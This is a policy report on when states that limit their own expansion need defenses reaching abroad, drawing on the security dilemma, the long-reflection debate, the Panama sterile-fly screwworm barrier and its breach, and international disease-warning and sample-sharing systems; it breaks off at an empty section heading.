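# Defenses That Require Reach Beyond One's Own Territory

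## What outward reach is and why restrained actors might need it

A state that gives up expansion still has to protect what it holds, and many of the threats it faces start abroad. A new strain of influenza can circulate in another country for weeks before the first infected traveler arrives. The computers that flood a hospital's network with junk traffic may be on three continents. Border checks and firewalls help, but sometimes the only good place to spot such a threat early or stop it is outside the state's territory.

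That is awkward for a restrained actor, meaning a state or other polity that has chosen to limit its own expansion or its use of power abroad. Japan, whose constitution has renounced war since 1947, is one example. The term also covers polities that do not exist yet, such as a future civilization that decides not to settle other star systems. Scholars of international relations have an older and looser term, "status-quo power", for a state content with its territory and influence. Such a state can still keep a navy in every ocean, whereas a restrained actor has limited its own options to some degree, often so that others will trust it.

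Outward reach means watching or acting in places one does not govern, for one's own protection. It does not require conquest, which replaces a place's government; settlement, which moves people in to stay; or influence, which uses aid, threats or propaganda to sway another government's decisions. For example, a veterinarian can count sick cattle across the border and phone the number home without taking anything or changing anyone's policy.

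But a restrained actor that sets up one listening post has some reason to worry that it will lead to a second. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), describes how states that want only to protect their possessions end up trying to control land or resources beyond them, and then have to protect those too. Jervis quoted the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years the generals showed him a new sphere to guard in order to protect India's gateways, which were "getting further and further away from India". Jervis thought the same process often works with power and influence.

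### Four kinds of reach

Most cases can be sorted by whether the defender only watches or also acts, and by whether the government of the place has agreed, by treaty, invitation or contract. Reach is called consented if the government has agreed and unconsented if it hasn't.

| | Consented | Unconsented |
|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | The US military tracks satellites with instruments in Western Australia, by agreement with the Australian government | An intelligence agency spies on a foreign network to learn what attack its users are preparing |
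| **Acting** | American and Panamanian crews release sterile flies in eastern Panama to keep a livestock parasite from moving north | A defender disables a relay server (a computer, often hijacked, through which an attacker routes an attack) in a country it never asked |

These categories are harder to separate in practice. US Cyber Command runs "hunt forward" missions, in which a team searches a foreign government's networks for intruders at that government's invitation. The team is there to watch, but its access could let it do more. Consent can also be partial and temporary. A government may give it when the owner of a server or the farmers under a flight path have had no say. The next government can withdraw it, so a defense that relies on consent depends on the host country's politics.

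Monitoring that needs no host country is the baseline for judging other kinds. A country can test sewage from arriving aircraft, log attacks on its own networks, or point a telescope at the sky from its own territory. It can also monitor from places nobody owns, such as the high seas or orbit. A satellite technically meets the definition of outward reach, but it needs no consent from the countries it passes over because it never enters their territory. Monitoring without a host has physical limits. A radar covers only the sky above its horizon, and a satellite cannot draw a blood sample or read the contents of a disk.

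### The offense-defense balance

An actor's need to reach outward depends a good deal on how well it can defend itself without doing so. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Jervis was writing about armies, so for him the offense had the advantage when it was easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The idea also applies to germs and software, where an attacker may want to wreck something without wanting to hold it.

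Jervis split the offense-defense balance into two questions. One is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces it could attack with. If fifty cents is enough and one country adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million. If the first country feels it has to answer that, it needs only $25 million, and as the exchange continues, the total added spending levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the neighbor must spend $200 million, the first country answers with $400 million, and the responses keep doubling. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is Jervis's, and it is why he expected arms races to settle down when defense is cheap.

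His other question is whether a government, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the blow. A government can wait for clear evidence that a rival means harm when defense is strong, but if striking first gives an advantage, waiting is too dangerous and it will act on hints.

Jervis uses Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars as a historical example. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to reveal its intentions and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already be in grave danger by then. Britain had more warning time, the interval between learning of a threat and its arrival. Austria's chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other states, and British leaders rejected the claim. Jervis attributes this disagreement mostly to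 Britain being less vulnerable, rather than to the British having better principles.

Whether the attacker has the advantage depends on the particular attacker, the particular defender and what each is trying to achieve, so the question has no general answer for "cyber" or "biology". A hospital that is well protected against a criminal gang may be helpless against a foreign intelligence service. Equipment that helps the defender in one war can also make an attack possible in another. Jervis noted that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield.

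### The security dilemma

Even purely protective reach can frighten the people it extends to. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) traced this kind of fear to any situation in which groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to be safe. Its power makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, which confirms the first group's fears. This starts what Herz called a "vicious circle", even if no group wants a war.

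Jervis observed that many of the means by which a state makes itself more secure make others less secure. Within a country, by contrast, a nervous householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its trade routes open, but a fleet able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. In this report's terms, the navy is an example of outward reach, and the bars are a home substitute, a measure taken entirely within one's own borders that achieves some or all of what outward reach would.

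The dilemma eases when defense is cheap, as the arithmetic above suggests. Jervis thought it eases more when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without threatening others. He wrote that this "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. Peaceful states can recognize one another, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its intentions early. His test of a purely defensive weapon is whether it can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns, and systems that warn of an attack pass this test.

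Skeptics at the disarmament conferences of the 1930s doubted that anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon is "offensive or defensive according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that making the distinction is impossible in many cases, including naval forces, but held that it is clear enough to be useful in some.

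His test counts against outward reach, because reach means operating in someone else's territory, but it doesn't count equally against every kind. A warning radar on an ally's hillside can only warn, and sterile flies would be of little use in an invasion. The test weighs more heavily against spying inside a foreign network, because the access that reveals an attack in preparation may also serve to launch one. This problem is central to American cyber defense on foreign networks. To the host, an intrusion meant to detect an attack may look identical to one meant to launch it.

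Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a state has more trouble proving it means no harm when defense has the advantage. Every state then adopts a defensive posture, including the greedy ones, so the posture reveals little and only large concessions convince anyone. In his view, states can reveal their motives safely only where offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. This is discouraging for restrained actors, who show restraint partly so that others will notice it.

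Jervis thought the security dilemma was "at its most vicious" when expansion was the only route to security. States must then behave like aggressors, even if they would gladly give up expansion in return for a guarantee of safety.

### Holding back on purpose: the long reflection

Most restrained actors today limit themselves because of a lost war, a treaty or a political tradition. Some philosophers give a more general reason that applies to humanity as a whole. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes the long reflection, an idea that William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted, as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. They would wait until afterwards to make irreversible choices about the far future, such as who settles the stars and under what rules.

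Early moves in space may be permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers what happens if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture. Whoever settled them first could then keep them indefinitely, and the values of a few early settlers would shape most of what follows. Within the solar system, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that seized even part of that could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. The same paper suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting grabs for resources in space, perhaps through temporary agreements.

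Waiting would lose little of humanity's potential, at least by one measure. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year. At that rate, a 10,000-year delay would lose one part in 500,000. Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* quotes proposed lengths ranging from "centuries" to millions of years.

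Hanson's own objection is that small local choices add up to irreversible change within decades. Preventing that change for centuries, he argues in a passage reprinted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people cut off from competition and growth may reason worse, and expresses doubt that Japan's long closure to the outside world produced any great advance.

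For a restrained actor, the more pressing difficulty is that the long reflection begins only once humanity is safe. In Ord's scheme, humanity first reaches "existential security", which *What is existential security* defines as a state where the total risk of existential catastrophe, across all time, is low. Felix Stocker objects, in a criticism summarized in the forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, that reaching this state would already require large, irreversible decisions about space and global government, which the reflection was supposed to come before. Whether a polity that stops expanding can also stop reaching outward is a separate question.

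### The argument

Put together, these ideas suggest a case against restraint:

1. Some threats to a restrained actor can be stopped only from outside its territory.
2. AI makes such threats more common or faster.
3. Nothing the actor can do at home is enough.
4. No one else will supply the protection.
5. So restraint must give way, and the actor must reach outward.

The argument for outward reach has a disreputable precedent. Jervis quotes a summary of Metternich's case for supervising the Italian states, which held that a bad step in one state's internal affairs may disturb the peace of another, that the disturbance is itself a kind of interference, and that a great power therefore has a duty to prevent the bad step. The same reasoning sounds modern if the bad step is running a careless laboratory rather than adopting a liberal constitution. This resemblance doesn't refute the argument,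 since pathogens do cross borders, but it is a reason to check each premise.

The argument works without the claim about AI. If the other three premises held in 1950, restraint was already in trouble then. AI would add urgency, and might explain why home defenses that used to be adequate no longer are, since a vaccine or software fix is of limited use if it arrives after the attack. Forethought expects rapid AI-driven discovery to bring dangers such as widely accessible bioweapons, and sees widespread surveillance as one way for those in power to reduce them.

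The premise that home measures are not enough looks like the weakest. It differs from the first premise because people may be able to survive a threat that they cannot stop from inside the country. Cheaper attacks also do not lead directly to more damage, because defenders adapt and will usually pay for any protection that costs less than the loss it prevents. Whether home measures are enough also depends on how much risk an actor will accept. Jervis observed that people who agree about the danger can still differ over how much they would give up for a bit more safety. No home measures will satisfy an actor that insists on zero risk, and measures abroad probably won't either.

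The conclusion also does not quite follow as it stands. It assumes that reaching outward works and that it does not provoke more danger than it removes, which the security dilemma gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that all reach is a breach of restraint. An actor that sends technicians at a foreign government's invitation gives up much less restraint than one that breaks into foreign computers, and some would say it gives up none.

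Each of the following cases tests one or more of these premises. The fly barrier in Panama and the tracking stations on foreign soil test whether some threats can be stopped only from outside a country's territory, and disease warning tests whether others will supply the protection. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software repaired with the help of AI test what a country can do at home. American, Japanese and German cyber operations show what relaxing restraint involves in practice, and proposals to prevent attacks everywhere take the conclusion nearly to its limit.

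## The sterile-fly barrier in Panama

For decades the United States kept a cattle parasite out of North America by releasing factory-bred sterile flies over the forests of eastern Panama, with Panama's agreement. Few ways of acting abroad are milder, so the barrier is a good first test of the claim that a country can stop some threats only from outside its territory. In 2023 the parasite got past the barrier, and by December 2026 it was spreading in Texas.

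The New World screwworm is a fly about the size of a housefly whose larvae eat living flesh. The female lays her eggs in wounds, even ones as small as a tick bite, or in the navels of newborn calves. The larvae burrow in, and an untreated animal may die within a week or two. Where the fly is common, up to 100 percent of newborn animals can have infested navels, according to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *New World Screwworm* (2026). The larvae also infest pets, deer and occasionally people.

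### How sterile flies suppress wild ones

The entomologist Edward Knipling proposed the remedy in 1935, as Dixon and Yousuf recount in *Ranchers herd it all as fewer cattle pressure beef prices; screwworm lurks*. Factory workers rear millions of screwworms and expose them to gamma radiation as pupae, the stage between larva and adult. The radiation makes the insects sterile but leaves them able to fly and mate. Workers also dye the pupae so that inspectors can tell factory flies from wild ones in traps. The pupae mature at a dispersal center, and crews release the adults from aircraft and trucks.

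The method works so well on screwworms because a female generally mates only once, while a male mates many times. If her one mate is sterile, her eggs never hatch. If she mated more than once, a fertile male could still father her young.

Suppose a wild population of a million males and a million females would grow fivefold each generation if left alone, and crews keep nine million sterile males in the area. Only one male in ten is fertile, so only a tenth of the females have young, and the next generation is half the size of the last. If the crews keep up the same releases, the population shrinks by a larger proportion each generation because a smaller share of the males are fertile. With one male in 19 now fertile, the wild population drops to about 130,000 of each sex, then to under 10,000, then to about 50.

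By the same arithmetic, sterile males must outnumber wild males by more than four to one to stop the growth of a population that would otherwise increase fivefold. Nine million sterile males can suppress a population with two million wild males, but one with 2.5 million would keep growing. If the sterile males are half as good at winning mates, the limit falls to about 1.1 million wild males. These numbers are invented, but they show how a barrier could hold for years while conditions slowly worsened and then fail quickly.

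### From Texas to the Darién Gap

Screwworms used to spend the winter in Mexico and South Texas and move north every spring, according to an old account reprinted in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026). The United States began releasing sterile flies in the 1950s. In 1966 the government declared the country free of screwworms except for Texas, which followed in 1982. Dixon and Yousuf estimate that the United States released 62.5 billion sterile flies from 1962 to 1980. It still recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026).

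A barrier in Texas was hard to maintain because flies were breeding just across the US border with Mexico, which is nearly 2,000 miles long. Panama's border with Colombia is only about a tenth of that length, and much of the land there is the roadless forest of the Darién Gap. The earlier campaign's 62.5 billion sterile flies work out at more than 60 million a week, whereas the later barrier in Panama used about 20 million. Part of the difference is that the earlier campaign also had to clear out wild flies, but a shorter barrier needs fewer sterile flies.

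So the United States pushed the line south, first through a joint commission with Mexico, founded in 1972, and then through Central America. Like the gateways of India in Balfour's complaint, this frontier kept getting further away, but it got shorter as it moved and stopped at a natural bottleneck. The barrier had no end date, because the fly still lives across much of South America and nobody tried to eradicate it there.

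In 1994, the United States and Panama set up the commission that runs the barrier. The US Department of Agriculture's animal health service and Panama's agriculture ministry manage the commission together. Since 2006, it has reared flies at its own plant in Pacora, Panama. Its field staff look for infested animals and teach ranchers to treat wounds. The United States pays 90 percent of the cost and Panama 10 percent. Few defenses on foreign territory have a host country that helps run and fund them. Panama had its own reasons to take part, since by 2006 all of the country except Darién province was free of the parasite.

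### The breach

Inspectors confirmed 621 cases in the barrier zone in 2022, the most since 2006. The commission raised production from 20 million to 24 million flies a week, hired temporary inspectors and stepped up its work with ranchers. Monthly cases fell by 30 percent from August to September, but in January 2023 the fly spread beyond the zone, and Panama declared a state of emergency.

The screwworm had reached Costa Rica by the middle of that year and Nicaragua by March 2024, according to McDonald's *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026). Mexico reported its first case, near the Guatemalan border, in November 2024. On June 3, 2026, federal officials found larvae in the navel of a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, according to USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*.

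The US total was 45 animal cases on August 10. It reached 116 by November 6, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). By December 4 it was 218, with 163 in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona, according to *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (Texas Business Brief, 2026). That is still few compared with the roughly 185,000 animal cases and more than 2,000 human cases that health authorities had reported in Mexico and Central America by the summer.

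As of August 2026, no government had published an explanation of why the barrier failed, nor had the World Organisation for Animal Health. The US Department of Agriculture has suggested some contributing factors. One is the growth of ranching in Darién, which had about 64,000 cattle in 2006 and 133,000 in 2022. More cattle means more wounds for flies to lay eggs in, so a fixed number of sterile flies has to compete with more wild ones. The department also mentioned ranchers who knew too little about treating wounds, and a decline in the supply and quality of materials for rearing the sterile flies.

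Several entomologists suspect that the factory flies contributed to the breach. By 2022 the commission had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, and specialists told McDonald that it should have replaced the strain at least every eight years, or even every two or three. Over many generations, factory-bred flies may adapt to factory life and become worse at attracting wild females. David Taylor, a retired entomologist, called this only a suspicion and noted that the plant has no direct way to test how well its flies perform in the field. Paul Kaiser, who held senior posts at two such plants, was more certain and called the breach "completely avoidable". Enrique Samudio, then the commission's Panamanian director, said in July 2023 that the fly "wasn't being effective enough", but he also pointed to growing cattle numbers, ranchers who failed to recognize the problem, and climate change.

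The weak-strain theory has a precedent. Dixon and Yousuf attribute the 1972 outbreak partly to uncompetitive males and partly to infested cattle moving north from drought-stricken southern Mexico.

Cattle smuggling is a weaker explanation for the breach, although it probably helped the fly spread after it got through. Kaiser pointed out that smugglers bring infested animals from Colombia into Darién every year, including the years when the barrier held. The herd and the strain seem more plausible as causes together than separately, since the herd adds wild flies and the strain makes each sterile fly less effective. But Maxwell Scott, an entomologist who works on improved strains, thinks nobody may ever know for certain.

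The program also had no reserve capacity. Its only plant could make about 100 million flies a week, far too few for an outbreak across Central America. A second plant, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, had closed in 2012, when the governments involved thought they no longer needed it. The program didn't have an all-male strain either, which would have kept it from wasting half its output on females. Scott field-tested one in 2018, but the commission decided against mass-producing it.

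### What the barrier cost and what its failure costs

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Barrier, regular US spending per year since 2012 | about $20 million |
| Emergency spending, fiscal 2024 to May 2026 | about $1 billion |
| Part of that for the new fly plant in Texas | $726 million |
| Projected damage if an outbreak like 1972 recurred | over $3 billion |
| Projected damage if the whole 1962–80 episode recurred | over $8 billion |

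The spending figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The damage estimates come from Dixon and Yousuf, who think the estimates are probably too low because today's ranchers have little experience with the fly. On these numbers, the Texas plant alone costs as much as the barrier does over 36 years.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to the barrier, because $20 million a year turned out not to be enough. The budget had stayed about the same since 2012 while prices rose and the herd in Darién grew. A program with a spare plant and fresh strains would have cost more, but probably not much more. Before 2012 the United States spent about $28 million a year, and for part of that time it paid for two plants.

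The table also leaves out lost trade. Mexico supplied more than 60 percent of US cattle imports in 2023 and 2024, about 1.25 million animals a year, until the United States closed the border to them. Some Texas feedlots that relied on Mexican cattle have shut down.

The Texas plant will open in April 2027, according to Charles, and should eventually produce up to 300 million flies a week. Meanwhile, Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the American response. The plant is a domestic substitute for the factory in Panama, but it can't replace the barrier. Crews will still have to release flies across Mexico and Central America to push the parasite back to the Darién Gap, then keep releasing them in Panama to hold it there.

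Defense at home has worked against a small outbreak. When screwworms infested deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, the federal government got rid of them within months for about $3.2 million. But it used sterile flies, and by then the only plant producing them was in Panama.

Americans could also live with the fly, as they did before the 1960s. In 1950, experts advised cattlemen to check their herds twice a week, and ranchers hired riders to find and treat infested animals. This option weakens the case for the barrier. The United States had to act abroad to keep the fly out altogether, but it could protect most of its cattle from within its own borders, at a much higher price and with many more dead calves.

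### The dispute over foreign surveillance

After the Texas calf case, Democrats blamed the Trump administration's budget cuts. Early in 2025 the administration had canceled foreign aid for projects run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, some of which monitored screwworm and bird flu in Central America. According to McDonald, the trade publication Agri-Pulse found that the stop-work orders went out days before the government reopened the border to Mexican cattle. The UN agency credited its work with preventing the fly's spread to the United States, and later confirmed that the cuts had delayed or reduced disease surveillance, laboratory work and veterinary training. The US animal health service also lost about 2,000 employees, or 23 percent of its staff, in a year, but it is not known how many of them worked on screwworm.

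Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, denies that the cuts did any harm. She says she found ten people working full time on screwworm and raised the number to more than 110. Former officials dispute the figure of ten. Rollins blames the Biden administration for letting migrants carry the parasite through the Darién Gap, a claim that Kaiser said "no data" support. She also wrongly said that her predecessors had secured no money; they had approved nearly $275 million in emergency funds.

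The fly was already in southern Mexico two months before Trump took office, which supports the administration on the narrow question of whether the cuts let it in. Taylor thinks its arrival in the United States became "inevitable" once it reached Nicaragua, because there weren't enough sterile flies to stop it. He thinks better surveillance might have tracked the fly but would not have stopped it. Joseph Annelli, a former emergency programs director at the animal health service, agreed that such cuts can weaken preparedness but traced the failure to neglect under several administrations.

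I find Taylor's point persuasive because the United States had more than three years of warning between the breach and the Texas calf, far longer than any country is likely to get with a human epidemic. It lacked sterile flies, and a plant to produce them takes years to build.

### Consent without control

The United States had Panama's consent throughout. The commission has lasted more than 30 years, through many changes of government in both countries, and it was still running after the barrier failed. But the barrier also depended on people who were not party to the agreement. The United States could pay for flies and for classes on wound care, but it had no authority to limit the number of cattle in Darién or to stop a rancher there from buying smuggled ones.

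Officials in Texas have more power. *A flesh-eating fly just crossed into Texas* (Hanna and Bynum, 2026) reports that within days of the first case, the state veterinarian had set up a quarantine zone reaching about 12 miles around it, and the local sheriff said the state would put checkpoints on the roads. By December, restricted zones covered all or part of 50 Texas counties.

As the fly moved north, the United States also needed Mexico's cooperation, which was harder to get. In April 2025 Rollins complained to her Mexican counterpart, Julio Berdegué, that Mexico was restricting the planes that dropped the flies and charging import duties on the flies themselves. Berdegué replied that the law required the American airline to work with a Mexican company, and that the airline had found one only in March. He added that the airline apparently lacked an American permit to drop live insects.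 Mexico had agreed to the releases in principle, but the program still needed Mexican aviation and customs officials to cooperate.

The United States could also put pressure on Mexico by refusing its cattle. It suspended imports in November 2024, resumed them in February 2025 and stopped them again in May. In July 2026 the Department of Agriculture announced a gradual reopening, on the condition that Mexico continue to carry out a joint plan against the fly. Closing the border is a domestic measure, and it probably slowed the parasite by discouraging ranchers from moving cattle north through Mexico. But using the closure to change what Mexico does inside its own territory is closer to influence than to defense, and the United States needed that influence less while the barrier in Panama held.

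## Disease warning from other countries

When an epidemic starts abroad, the doctors and nurses treating the patients are the first who can notice it. Every other country depends on their report, on the laboratory that confirms it, and on the government that decides whether to pass it on. The host country often does most of this work itself, whereas in Panama American crews help drop the flies. Disease warning is therefore a good test of the premise that no one else will provide the protection.

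### From a clinic in Congo to a decision abroad

On April 24, 2026, a health worker in Bunia, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell ill with fever and bleeding, and later died. On May 5, the World Health Organization (WHO) received an alert about an unknown illness in a mining area of the same province, where four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory ran its standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. The samples then went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the far side of the country, which confirmed Ebola in eight of them on May 15, according to WHO (2026). Sequencing showed that the virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species that the provincial laboratory's test cannot detect.

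The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give a government that finds something like this 48 hours to assess the event. It must then notify WHO within 24 hours if at least two of four conditions are met: the event has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza. The deaths of four health workers would probably have met at least two of the four conditions before anyone knew the cause.

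WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency, as Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did within two days of Congo's announcement. But WHO cannot send investigators without the host country's agreement, and a government that hides an outbreak faces no penalty.

The regulations partly make up for this by letting WHO follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. WHO learned of Covid-19 this way on December 31, 2019, when its staff noticed a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website. Several organizations now scan local news and official notices for signs of outbreaks, including BEACON, an open-access program at Boston University. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) lists four clusters of illness that BEACON logged in Congo, Burundi and South Sudan between March 9 and April 22.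 Each looked like a hemorrhagic fever, the first tests did not identify a cause, and no government published one later.

The earliest report came 67 days before the laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola. Nobody has shown that any of the four clusters belonged to the outbreak, and one was far from the others, so the 67 days can't be counted as lost warning. Undiagnosed fevers are common in the region, and an agency that treated each one as an emergency would soon run out of staff. Bhadelia and colleagues conclude more narrowly that someone should keep investigating when the usual tests come back negative.

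Scanning open reports is the cheapest way to watch for disease abroad. An analyst can do it without leaving the country or asking any government for permission. But it works only if someone near the patients publishes something, and it cannot identify a virus. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) report in *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* that the outbreak had begun in February and that health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

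The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had about 25 staff in Congo at the time but learned of the outbreak only on May 14, according to Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, said the agency used to be "the first or second call" in such cases. The US government issued a health alert to the public soon after May 14. A country with no staff in Congo could have read the news on May 15, so in this case having people there gave the United States about one day's head start.

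This understates what foreign help can do, because outside money and training may determine whether the host detects an outbreak at all. But it separates two things a country might want from such reach: for somebody to find the outbreak, which benefits everyone, and to hear about it first, which was of very little use in May 2026.

### What earlier warning is worth

If infections double every T days, a response that starts L days sooner faces 2^(L/T) times fewer infections. When T is 5 and L is 21, that is 2^4.2, or about 18 times fewer, so an outbreak that would have reached 1,000 infections has only about 54. A health department that can trace the contacts of 60 patients could contain the smaller outbreak but not the larger one.

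| Doubling time | Acting 7 days sooner | Acting 21 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times fewer infections | 128 times fewer |
| 5 days | 2.6 times fewer | 18 times fewer |
| 12 days | 1.5 times fewer | 3.4 times fewer |
| 30 days | 1.2 times fewer | 1.6 times fewer |

Early warning helps most against fast-spreading diseases, though these also tend to reach other countries sooner, leaving less time to act on it. Early genetic estimates put the doubling time of the Congolese outbreak at roughly 12 days. At that rate, infections grew about 3.4-fold in the 21 days between the health worker's first symptoms and the laboratory result. (WHO called this a four-week gap, but its own dates make it about three.) A test in Bunia that could detect Bundibugyo might have saved ten days, which would have cut infections by almost half. The CDC's one-day lead corresponds to a difference of about 6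 percent in infections.

In the formula, L is the number of days by which the response moves forward, which may be fewer than the days of extra notice. A government that hears three weeks sooner but uses two of those weeks to decide what to do responds only one week sooner. With a five-day doubling time, its advantage falls from a factor of 18 to 2.6. If it does nothing, L is zero and the warning has no effect. The formula also assumes steady exponential growth, so it stops working once many people are immune or have changed their behavior.

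Uganda and Congo both confirmed Bundibugyo virus on May 15. By August 22 Uganda had recorded 20 cases and Congo 5,514, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). By December 2 Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda had the easier task because it caught its first imported cases early, whereas the virus had already spread undetected for months in Congo, which was fighting it in a war zone. The rest of the world had six months' notice of an epidemic that had no approved vaccine or treatment and was still growing in December.

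Warnings from other countries also don't help when an outbreak starts at home. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators from within the United States, and the FBI traced the spores to a US Army laboratory. If AI makes pathogens easier to produce, more outbreaks may begin wherever an attacker chooses, which would make detection at home more valuable relative to detection abroad.

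Outbreaks that WHO confirmed between 1996 and 2009 give some idea of how much sooner better surveillance has detected disease. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) found that the median delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14. The delay before the public heard of it fell from 40 days to 19. If cases double every five days, a public warning that comes 21 days earlier comes when there are about one-eighteenth as many cases.

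The study measured a trend but could not show how much of it was due to foreign surveillance. The internet spread during those years, many health systems improved, and the current regulations took effect in 2007. Start dates are also estimates, and researchers may move them back as they learn more, as they did in Congo. Still, most of the improvement came through public announcements, which reached every country at once, and no country needed a foreign outpost to receive them.

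### Why samples are harder to get than news

A report that a disease exists is enough to put hospitals on alert, but scientists need the pathogen or its genetic sequence to make tests and vaccines. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later, a week before the United States confirmed its first case.

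Influenza has the oldest system for sharing samples. WHO has coordinated it since 1952, with national laboratories in more than 120 countries. The laboratories test patients for influenza throughout the year and send some of the viruses to a few larger centers, which check how far each strain has changed and whether antibodies produced in response to the existing vaccine still recognize it. Twice a year, WHO convenes experts to recommend strains for the next vaccine. Laboratories in the network then prepare versions of the viruses that grow well in production, and manufacturers use them to make the vaccine.

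Vaccine production takes about six months, so the experts must choose in February the strains for the next northern winter. A northern country that looked only at its own patients would know a good deal about the winter just ending but less about strains spreading elsewhere that might arrive next. No country can collect all of that information within its own borders, but any country can get it by joining the network and contributing samples.

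In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending H5N1 samples to the network. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Indonesians were supplying the virus for free, and in a pandemic the resulting vaccine would go first to countries that could pay for it. Indonesia argued that its sovereignty covered viruses found on its territory.

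Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories could no longer tell whether the virus was changing or whether candidate vaccines would still work. They were right, and this danger gave Indonesia its bargaining power. After four years of talks, WHO's members agreed in 2011 on a framework for influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Companies that receive these viruses sign contracts promising, for example, to reserve a share of their pandemic vaccine for WHO. Manufacturers that use the network also help pay for it. Indonesia's complaint was fair enough that other governments changed the rules, but withholding samples was dangerous, and the world was lucky that H5N1 didn't start spreading easily between people during those years.

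A host may also stay silent because reporting an outbreak can lead other countries to restrict travel. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on November 24, 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science. In May 2026, WHO advised countries not to close their borders to Congo or Uganda, partly because people would then cross at places nobody was monitoring. But WHO can't stop countries from closing their borders, so a government that finds an unexplained cluster of deaths has reason to wait for another test before reporting it.

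### The unfinished pandemic annex

Governments are negotiating a similar bargain for other pathogens. WHO's governing assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share. Countries can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

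As of December 2026 the annex was still unfinished. The assembly had hoped to adopt it in May but gave negotiators another year, until the assembly of May 2027. In November the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access to samples and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two main proposals, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories under WHO, the use of existing sequence databases, and binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may use them and on what terms, and when a company begins to owe something in return.

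Genetic sequences make the last of these especially difficult. In 2007 Indonesia could withhold a virus by keeping its samples. Today a company can design a vaccine from a sequence file, and once that file is in an open database, it is hard to make everyone who downloads it sign a contract. Requiring registration would help countries claim their share, but it could also slow down research that everyone wants done quickly.

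The contracts are also in dispute. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. One option is to put standard contracts in the annex, and another is to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. The list of pathogens was also unsettled in September, when the draft still included the possibility of leaving out influenza, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

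### The United States outside WHO

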